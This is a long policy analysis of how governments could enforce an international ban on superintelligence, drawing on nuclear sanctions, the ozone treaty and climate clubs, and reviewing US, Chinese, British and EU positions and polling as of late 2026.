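Members of the convention later spent years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would endanger commercial and military secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies could make the same objection, since an inspector who copied a model's weights would have taken the company's most valuable asset. Baker and colleagues propose confidentially analysing the data from monitored chips, so that a foreign government would learn whether a data centre had complied without seeing its models or code.

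## Sanctions, trade measures and rewards for states

Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to penalize it and deal with states that never joined an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for how to do this. They treat severe economic sanctions as a baseline and think enforcement would have to be very strong, because a state might expect AGI to let it dominate the world.

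### The steps of pressure

A coalition would normally start with private warnings, public condemnation and an offer of terms for joining. If diplomacy failed, it could take the steps in the table. The timings are rough estimates.

| Step | What the holdout loses | When it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans | Foreign travel and recruits | Within weeks |
| Asset freezes | Money held abroad | Within days |
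| Loss of cloud services | Rented computing power | Within hours |
| Loss of chips | New and replacement hardware | After months |
| Trade restrictions | Export income and imported goods | After months or years |
| Penalties on third parties | Its remaining trading partners | After months or years |

Penalties on third parties can be powerful. From 2012 the United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of its financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and in November 2013 Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement. That took nearly two years, whereas 1,000 H100 chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 12 days. A coalition that worked through the steps in order would probably be too late. It would do better to cut off cloud services and chips first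 and agree on the later steps in advance.

American law offers a precedent for setting sanctions in advance. The Glenn Amendment cuts off a wide range of aid and trade to a country that newly acquires nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, explains that the president cannot simply decline to apply such laws once there is reliable evidence of a violation. A similar law for AI could require cloud companies to close a holdout's accounts within a day of an official finding.

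In a post on states outside its proposed agreement, MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from those states, because their companies could otherwise undercut competitors that bear the cost of complying. MIRI worries that even a few researchers who moved to a holdout state could speed up its work considerably. Members would therefore forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

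### Nuclear sanctions and the selection effect

The best evidence on whether such threats work comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) combines a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It concludes that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one.

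Sanctions ended a nuclear weapons programme in only three of the 22 cases in which the United States imposed them, according to a set of reviews of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). This count understates the effect of sanctions, since it leaves out governments that never started a programme because they feared them.

Studying only the sanctions that were imposed creates a selection effect, because the states that end up under sanctions are the ones that had already decided they could bear them. Suppose 20 governments each value a nuclear weapon at 50 units. Fifteen trade heavily with the United States and would lose 80 from sanctions, while the other five would lose only 20. If all 20 believe the threat of sanctions, the 15 never start a weapons programme, and the five go ahead and continue under sanctions. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions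 would count five failures out of five, although the threat had stopped three-quarters of the potential programmes.

In the 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons much more likely. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades after, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher. The states that still pursued a bomb were mostly isolated and had little American trade or aid to lose.

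Sanctions can still end a programme if its leaders underestimated them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed the new laws, so they had not expected such penalties, and both depended on the United States for their defence. In 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after facing international sanctions that were probably broader than they had expected.

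Other developments could explain why fewer countries started programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, only a few years before the American laws, and exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, notes that Miller's result holds after accounting for which countries had ratified the treaty, but that the treaty's existence may have made threats of sanctions more credible to everyone. Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to keep both sides' allies from getting the bomb. If Coe is right, sanctions against small AI holdouts will also work much better when the United States and China impose them together.

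### How far the nuclear evidence carries over

Miller's theory applies only when the target depends on the states that threaten it, and in AI almost every country does. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts 12 countries that make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, compared with 31 that run nuclear power programmes. Eleven of the 12 belong to the group of exporters that coordinates nuclear controls, so a country that pursues a bomb risks losing fuel for its power stations. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, since a single Dutch company makes the essential lithography machines. A holdout cut off from chips would lose them both for its banned project and for the ordinary AI that its businesses use.

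A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip can keep working for years. If a tenth of a country's remaining chips fail each year, 59% will still work after five years. The threat of cutting off chip supplies is therefore most effective against a state that has not yet built up a large stock.

Timing is more encouraging. Some states already have large AI programmes, but none began them under a credible threat of sanctions for building superintelligence. In this respect they are more like Taiwan in the 1970s than North Korea today. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's doctoral thesis, finds that a credible threat can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. A coalition that announced its penalties soon could still change such a state's plans.

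The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on what a state stands to gain. A nuclear weapon mainly protects a government against attack. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth and military dominance would accept much heavier losses to get it, so sanctions would probably deter a smaller share of states from pursuing it than from pursuing nuclear weapons.

### Promising relief

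To deter a state, a threat of sanctions also has to include a promise not to impose them if the state complies. Suppose a government would lose 100 units from sanctions, and believes they are 90% likely if it builds superintelligence and 40% likely if it does not. Building then adds only 50 units to its expected loss. If the government believes sanctions are 90% likely either way, the threat does not deter it at all.

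Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) makes this argument, listing cases in which the United States damaged its own credibility. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States overthrew its government in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later NATO's air campaign helped topple its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States abandoned its nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence indicated that Iran was complying.

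As a deterrent, American chip controls have the same flaw. China cannot get them lifted by halting its largest training runs, because the United States also uses them to preserve its military and economic lead. Miller suggests granting relief promptly, involving Congress in the deal, and putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. For AI, the United States would have to decide which restrictions it would lift in return for a halt, even if it still disagreed with China about Taiwan or trade.

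### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined trade restrictions with payments. It limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Countries benefit from the ozone layer whether or not they help to protect it, so each had an incentive to let others pay for protecting it. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on plastic pollution, describes trade restrictions as a way to stop such free-riding and encourage countries to join.

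*Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the trade rules. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They also had to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, unless they had objected to the list, and discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. A non-member that obeyed the limits and reported its data could be exempt.

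Exporting countries also had a reason to persuade their customers to join the treaty. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the treaty measured a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 had a consumption of 70 tonnes if its customer was a member and 100 tonnes if its customer was a non-member.

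Poorer countries got money and ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. China and India joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, and the fund has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, and today every member of the United Nations belongs to it. The effect of the trade restrictions is difficult to separate from that of the money, because both applied at the same time.

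An AI treaty could copy several of these rules. If it limited each member's computing capacity, chips that a member sold to non-members could count towards that member's limit. The exemption for non-members that follow the rules would be useful for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not recognised as a state by most governments. Money need not be an obstacle, since the ozone fund's pledges over 35 years add up to about a month of Anthropic's revenue at its late 2026 rate.

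The ozone treaty had an easier task, though. The chemical company DuPont announced in 1986 that it could be selling substitutes for the main CFCs within five years, and many American industries later switched faster or more cheaply than they had predicted. A leader who wants power over other states has no obvious substitute for superintelligence. The sums were also smaller. The OECD cites an estimate that CFCs were involved in $28 billion of American goods and services a year in 1987, which is roughly $80 billion in today's money, or a little more than the annual revenue of Anthropic alone.

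Members also had to consider banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any. They decided this was not feasible because customs officers could not identify such products. AI has the same problem, since nobody can tell from a drug or a car whether it was designed with an illegal AI model. A ban on a holdout's AI services would be easier to enforce, at least against customers who pay through banks.

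### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) modeled how a coalition could grow without forcing anyone to join. Each country pays the full cost of cutting its own greenhouse gas emissions but gets only a small share of the benefit. With ten identical countries, a country acting alone would choose a carbon price at 10% of the level best for the world. A treaty without penalties does little better, because the agreed carbon price rises as more countries join, and each country then saves more by leaving. In the simplest version of the model, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. Ten countries would form five pairs, with a carbon price at 20% of the best level.

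Nordhaus proposes a club whose members all adopt a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He estimates that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries as long as the carbon price was no higher than about $50. For a club to succeed, he says, each member must gain from belonging and want to stay, and shutting out or penalising non-members must cost the members little.

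A broad tariff puts more pressure on holdouts than a narrow one. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that a climate club could achieve 33–68% of what the best global carbon prices would, while border taxes on the carbon in imports would achieve only 3.4%. MIRI's import ban on AI services resembles a carbon border tax because it affects only one kind of product. A holdout that exports oil or clothing would lose little from the ban, but a tariff on all its exports would give it a real reason to join.

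Even a broad tariff would cost a country little compared with what it might hope to gain from superintelligence. A 5% tariff on a country with a $1 trillion economy that sells $200 billion of goods a year to the coalition would cost it at most $10 billion a year. That may be enough to make it accept a carbon price. But if its leaders expect superintelligence to double the economy, success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and the tariff would outweigh the expected gain only if they thought their project had less than a 1% chance of success. Withholding chips could reduce the chance to that level, so tariffs would work best as an addition to chip controls.

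A climate club can do a lot of good without every country, because cutting 80% of emissions avoids much of the damage. But a coalition against superintelligence could include 190 countries and still fail if a single country builds it. Few states are capable of building it, though, so the coalition needs those few more than it needs many members.

Whether leaders believe in the danger also matters. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states that understood the danger would want to join a ban and help enforce it. It concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might go ahead. Sanctions are needed mainly for such leaders.

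### Rewards

In the first section's model, rewards have an advantage over penalties because a state that complies is certain to get the reward, while a state that violates suffers the penalty only if it is caught. At a 50% chance of detection, a reward of 10 deters as much as a penalty of 20. But a coalition has to reward every state that complies, including those that would never have built dangerous AI, whereas it only has to punish violators. Rewards can also encourage blackmail, since a government might start a project to be rewarded for stopping it.

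Saunders and colleagues disagree with Miller about rewards. Miller thinks rewards are less effective than sanctions, partly because they failed to stop the French and Pakistani nuclear programmes. Coe replies that both governments expected to get the benefits whatever they did. To influence a state, a reward, like a penalty, has to depend on what the state does.

MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses. Poorer members would also receive technical help, and rich countries would pay much of the cost of monitoring. If a country uses 10,000 chips in another member's data centre, the coalition can close its account at once, but a country with that many chips on its own territory could expel the inspectors and reach the draft treaty's training limit in 28 hours.

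The history of nuclear power suggests that sharing a dangerous technology can sometimes help to control it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Critics call this a loophole because members also learn how to make bombs. India used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada for its first nuclear test in 1974. But Miller finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons, and he lists 28 that never did. Such programmes attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and depend on imported fuel. Supplying a country with supervised AI chips would also make its work more visible, but it could misuse the chips much more quickly than a power station.

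States could also share the revenue from permitted AI. Suppose such AI earned $1 trillion a year, companies paid 5% of that into a common fund, and the fund divided the money by population among countries with 4 billion people in total. Each country would get $12.50 per person a year, or $625 million for a country of 50 million. A poor country with no AI industry to give up would welcome this, but the money would not persuade a government with a real chance of building superintelligence.

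### Security guarantees

Some states want dangerous technology because they fear their neighbours. Bell (2023) lists sanctions, alliances, defence commitments, arms sales and the stationing of troops among the tools the United States has used to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A protected ally has less need for its own bomb and knows it could lose that protection by building one.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that this bargain cannot work for AI. It says most American allies gave up the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself did little. It says Washington cannot offer similar guarantees about AI, because no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that somebody else would punish an attacker. It adds that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons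 since the treaty.

The cybersecurity argument applies more to a ban on today's AI than to one on superintelligence. MIRI's draft would let states keep their existing models, including those that find and fix security flaws. The nuclear record is also better than it sounds. Israel probably had its first weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

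The objection is stronger for superintelligence itself. A nuclear guarantee threatens retaliation after an attack, but retaliation may be impossible against a country that controls a superintelligence. Allies may also fear an American superintelligence as much as a Chinese one, and an American guarantee cannot protect them from the United States. Written promises would not reassure them much. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia invaded it 20 years later.

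The United States could let allied inspectors work permanently inside American data centres, which would be more useful than a promise of retaliation. Their role would be similar to that of the about 28,500 American troops in South Korea, who are there partly so that an attack on the country would draw the United States into the war at once. Although the inspectors could not defend their countries, they could warn them early, and a superpower that expelled them would reveal its intentions. The coalition could also promise members help from its best permitted models after a cyberattack.

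### Small holdouts

North Korea is the usual example of a state that sanctions cannot stop. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes nearly three decades of American efforts to restrain North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes with international and unilateral sanctions. The policy had limited success earlier, when it included economic and political incentives, but North Korea was still producing highly enriched uranium in 2020. The most successful deal, in 1994, froze its plutonium production for eight years. According to CNAS, the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, and North Korea secretly began enriching uranium.

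North Korea could mine its own uranium and build its own reactor, but it cannot make advanced chips. Sanctions might therefore work by keeping chips out of its hands, even though they failed as punishment. Money would not be the main obstacle, since North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. At that year's prices, that sum would buy about 48,000 H100 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days. But North Korea would have to buy the chips from smugglers and hide a site that used about 48 megawatts. To prevent this, the coalition would need to watch chip dealers in other countries more closely than North Korea's bank accounts.

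A rich, open country would be a more attractive base for a company fleeing a ban, but it would also be far easier to deter. A small Gulf state, for example, buys American chips, relies on American military protection and keeps much of its wealth in Western markets. By Miller's reasoning, a credible threat should deter such a state from ever hosting the company.

### Pursuing companies and individuals abroad

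A coalition could also pursue the people behind a project. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, compares this with the work of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for grave crimes such as genocide and war crimes. He reasons that private companies are likely to do most AI development, so bodies that inspect states, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, are only a partial model for enforcement. Without international oversight, a company could do banned work in a country with lax rules and profit from it elsewhere.

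The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes only when national courts are unwilling or unable to. A court for AI cases could follow the same principle, leaving most cases to domestic prosecutors and stepping in when a government protected its own company. The ICC's members must also hand over suspects and evidence. A similar duty would matter in AI cases, where the chips, researchers and company may all be in different countries.

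Pearce does not regard the International Criminal Court as a model of best practice. It cannot prosecute companies, and he thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under such a court. He suggests that a treaty at least include some penalty for developers, like the fines in the EU's AI Act.

The ICC's record is mixed. It issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023, but Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited the following year. In 2025 the Philippines handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte, who had taken the country out of the court while in office. Leaders are fairly safe, then, while they or their allies hold power. AI researchers have less protection and more reason to travel, so a warrant valid in more than 120 countries might deter many of the specialists a holdout would need to recruit. But the United States, China and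 Russia have never joined the ICC, and an AI court without them could not reach most of the leading developers.

### Middle powers as targets

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States imposed the sanctions its laws required. American farmers risked losing wheat sales to Pakistan, and Congress exempted food exports within two months. In October Congress let the president waive many of the remaining sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it made this power indefinite, as the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) records. Neither country gave up its weapons. In 2008 the United States persuaded other exporters to let India buy civilian nuclear technology.

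A middle power is harder to punish than North Korea because other countries want its trade and its help against their rivals. A law that requires sanctions lasts only as long as the legislature chooses not to weaken it. If India or France started a superintelligence project, the coalition's exporters would immediately lobby against a trade embargo. Restrictions on chips would probably last longer, because they would hurt fewer companies outside the AI industry. They would also hinder the project more, since neither country can make advanced AI chips itself.

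### Middle powers acting together

Middle powers could also form the coalition themselves, as Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their coalition would restrict trade with states that pursued superintelligence and grow until it could pressure even the superpowers.

If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan formed such a coalition, they could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia sells to American companies. But TSMC earned about 70% of its revenue from North American customers in 2024, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on the United States for their defence. Miller's condition of dependence therefore works against them, because the United States could threaten them more credibly than they could threaten it. American companies would also keep the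 millions of chips they already have.

Middle powers can create a treaty without the great powers, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada led the negotiations, and more than 160 countries joined without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines and made the weapon disreputable. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Although a partial ban on landmines still saves lives, a ban on superintelligence that left out the two states leading in AI would not prevent disaster.

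Middle powers could still help before the superpowers agree. They could train inspectors, offer a neutral place to test verification methods, and refuse to host companies that move to escape a ban. They could also commit now to joining any agreement between the United States and China, which would answer the objection that a third country would overtake both.

### The United States and China

No coalition could easily impose sanctions on China or the United States. China exported about $3.6 trillion of goods in 2024, and many countries depend on it for products they cannot quickly replace. The United States issues the currency used for much of world trade, so the usual financial sanctions depend on its cooperation.

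The United States and China can hurt each other with trade measures, but perhaps not for long enough to deter a superintelligence project. In April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China responded with 125%. Within about a month both sides had cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points because the damage was too great. A superintelligence project could last for years, and each side would know that the other might give in again before it ended.

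The most credible penalty for either superpower is that the other would resume building advanced AI. Imposing this penalty requires no vote in Congress, help from allies or loss of trade, but it would restart the race that the agreement was supposed to end. The threat deters only if each government fears the other's project more than it values its own, and if each can detect a violation early enough to respond.

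## Whether governments would adopt such measures

Governments could take many of the steps described so far without waiting for new technology, such as licensing large training runs, stopping chip sales and putting inspectors in declared data centres. Scher and Thiergart's hopeful conclusion about verification assumed substantial political will, which so far is missing. In December 2026, none of the governments that host the leading AI companies supported a ban on superintelligence.

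### The United States

Donald Trump's public position on AI shifted during the autumn of 2026, but he did not come close to supporting a ban. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the United Nations on 22 September. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

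Limits that bound both countries equally would meet the condition about China. But Trump's officials distrust the institutions that might supervise such limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Kratsios's objection, read narrowly, applies to a UN agency but not to a treaty under which two governments inspect each other.

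Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although AI does not seem to have decided votes outside some local races. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still unlikely to become law. It lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill with 41 of the 100 votes. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, and only a president can negotiate one.

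Supporters of a ban can't simply wait for another president. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a project starting when his term ends would need about a hundredth of the computation it needs today. The new Congress is more likely to pass narrower rules, such as compulsory testing or incident reports, by attaching them to a bill that Trump wants to sign. The current Congress is using the annual defence bill this way for chip exports.

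### China and the summits

Xi Jinping has been more willing than Donald Trump to talk about restraint. *'Under human control'* (Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes a further appeal in November. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control at the summit, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). China has also promoted a new international organisation for cooperation on AI since July 2025.

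China gives up little by calling for a halt, because the United States would lose more from one. American officials therefore have reason to discount these speeches. An offer to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence of China's intentions.

During the September visit, the governments made two modest agreements, to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident. Stan reports that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

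The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but they do not specifically concern systems that surpass humans, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, and the Chinese one says "AI Dialogue".

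Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to launch no major military operation without human involvement. The pledge widens a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. The pledge concerns how armies use AI, so both countries remain free to develop any system they like. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions only the military one.

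The rivalry continued, and the new American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on the day of the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip curbs as a test of the détente. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have tariffs to discuss. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Trump had gained little from the year's three summits.

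Scher and colleagues sketched six stages for reaching a treaty. The incident channel is about half of the second stage, and the other half is governments telling each other about large training runs.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government had set out its position months before it declined to support Alex Sobel's bill. When the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not endorse one (Hansard, 2026). She said that existing regulators would supervise most AI at the point of use, and that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depended on being competitive in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already objected that nobody could regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator.

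Several peers doubted that a moratorium was possible. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable, and Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but unachievable while Trump was president. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme. He feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first if the West restricted itself. Al-Qaeda is a poor example at present, because it could hardly buy and hide the chips for a large training run, but his worry will become more reasonable as algorithms improve. However, he was arguing against a one-sided moratorium, while the peers were debating an international one.

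Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law. Such backbench bills seldom pass without the government's help, because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time. By January, more than 100 parliamentarians, about 7% of the members of the two houses, had backed ControlAI's campaign.

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier models but has not proposed to prohibit superintelligence. In November 2025 the European Commission, worried about competitiveness, proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. France has similarly mixed motives. President Emmanuel Macron hosted talks on AI safety in Paris in November 2026, and less than a month later eight European groups agreed there to collaborate to "win the AI race", as Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) put it.

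### What the declarations require

Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and would establish a body with some of the same tasks. The published list of signatories does not include the United States, China, Britain or France. Of the governments with the most control over the chip supply, only the Netherlands signed. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not.

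The next day António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, according to Aguirre. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Only the Security Council could impose duties on every UN member, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

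Companies joined governments in signing the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. All six governments except France had signed the September call, but 15 other countries that signed in September did not sign this one. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it either.

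The companies that signed the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of non-sensitive findings. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing of them where no such standards exist. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak to bind them. The text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

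| Statement | Who made it | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries, European Commission | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 25 September | United States, China | Keep talking and open a channel for undefined incidents |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 countries, 10 companies | Political promises without deadlines or penalties |
| Shenzhen military pledge, 19 November | United States, China | An unwritten method for keeping humans involved |
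| Call for a global framework, 23 November | UN Secretary-General | Nothing |

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot bind its members.

### What the polls measure

Large majorities in the United States and Britain tell pollsters that they want superintelligence restricted. The table paraphrases the questions.

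| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (YouGov), September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes, 16% no |
| ControlAI (YouGov), January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban developing smarter-than-human AI? | 60% yes |
| ControlAI (YouGov), January 2025 | The same adults | Should developers have to prove that AI is safe before release? | 87% yes |
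| Special Competitive Studies Project (Gallup), spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe, or never be built? | 64% chose one of these |

Measured support depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the ControlAI poll, support among the same respondents was 27 percentage points higher for proof of safety than for a ban, and sampling error in a poll that size is only about two points. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI, so it does not measure support for a permanent ban. Questions about a pause show a similar effect. In April 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a six-month pause,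 depending on the framing, while the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% that month with different wording.

Most of the sponsors have an interest in the results. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for a prohibition, and the AI Policy Institute favours regulation. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, and in its survey 79% also thought it important that America have more advanced AI than other countries. None of the questions in the table offered a choice between a ban and falling behind China, which is how opponents in Congress would present the issue.

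All these polls were also taken before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind. Support for restrictions looks broad but not very strong, since Transformer judged that AI decided few votes in November.

### Whether racing serves either power

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority, a country that seems close to building it gives its rivals a reason to attack. A system that powerful would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and even a controllable one would concentrate power so heavily that it could undermine democracy in the United States. China's leaders have a similar reason for caution, because the Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army, the press and the largest companies.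 Lord Hunt argued more simply in the House of Lords that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems.

This argument persuades a government only if it believes in the danger and has some trust in its rival. The example from the first section shows how the two interact. The prize is worth 100, a catastrophe costs 1,000, abstaining earns a reward of 10, and nobody enforces anything. Let c be a leader's estimate of the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and q the estimated chance that the rival will build one anyway. Building is worth 100(1 − c) − 1,000c, and abstaining is worth 10 − 1,000cq. The leader therefore holds back if

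q < (1,100c − 90)/(1,000c).

| Leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Holds back if the rival's chance of building is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never holds back |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |

If a leader puts the danger at 5%, even complete trust in the rival is not enough to justify holding back. At 20%, the leader can hold back even while thinking that the rival will probably cheat, up to a 65% chance. Fear of domination lowers that threshold to 46% if the leader counts a rival's safe success as a loss of 100. No inspection system would help with a president who considers the danger a hoax, which is the case in the top row of the table.

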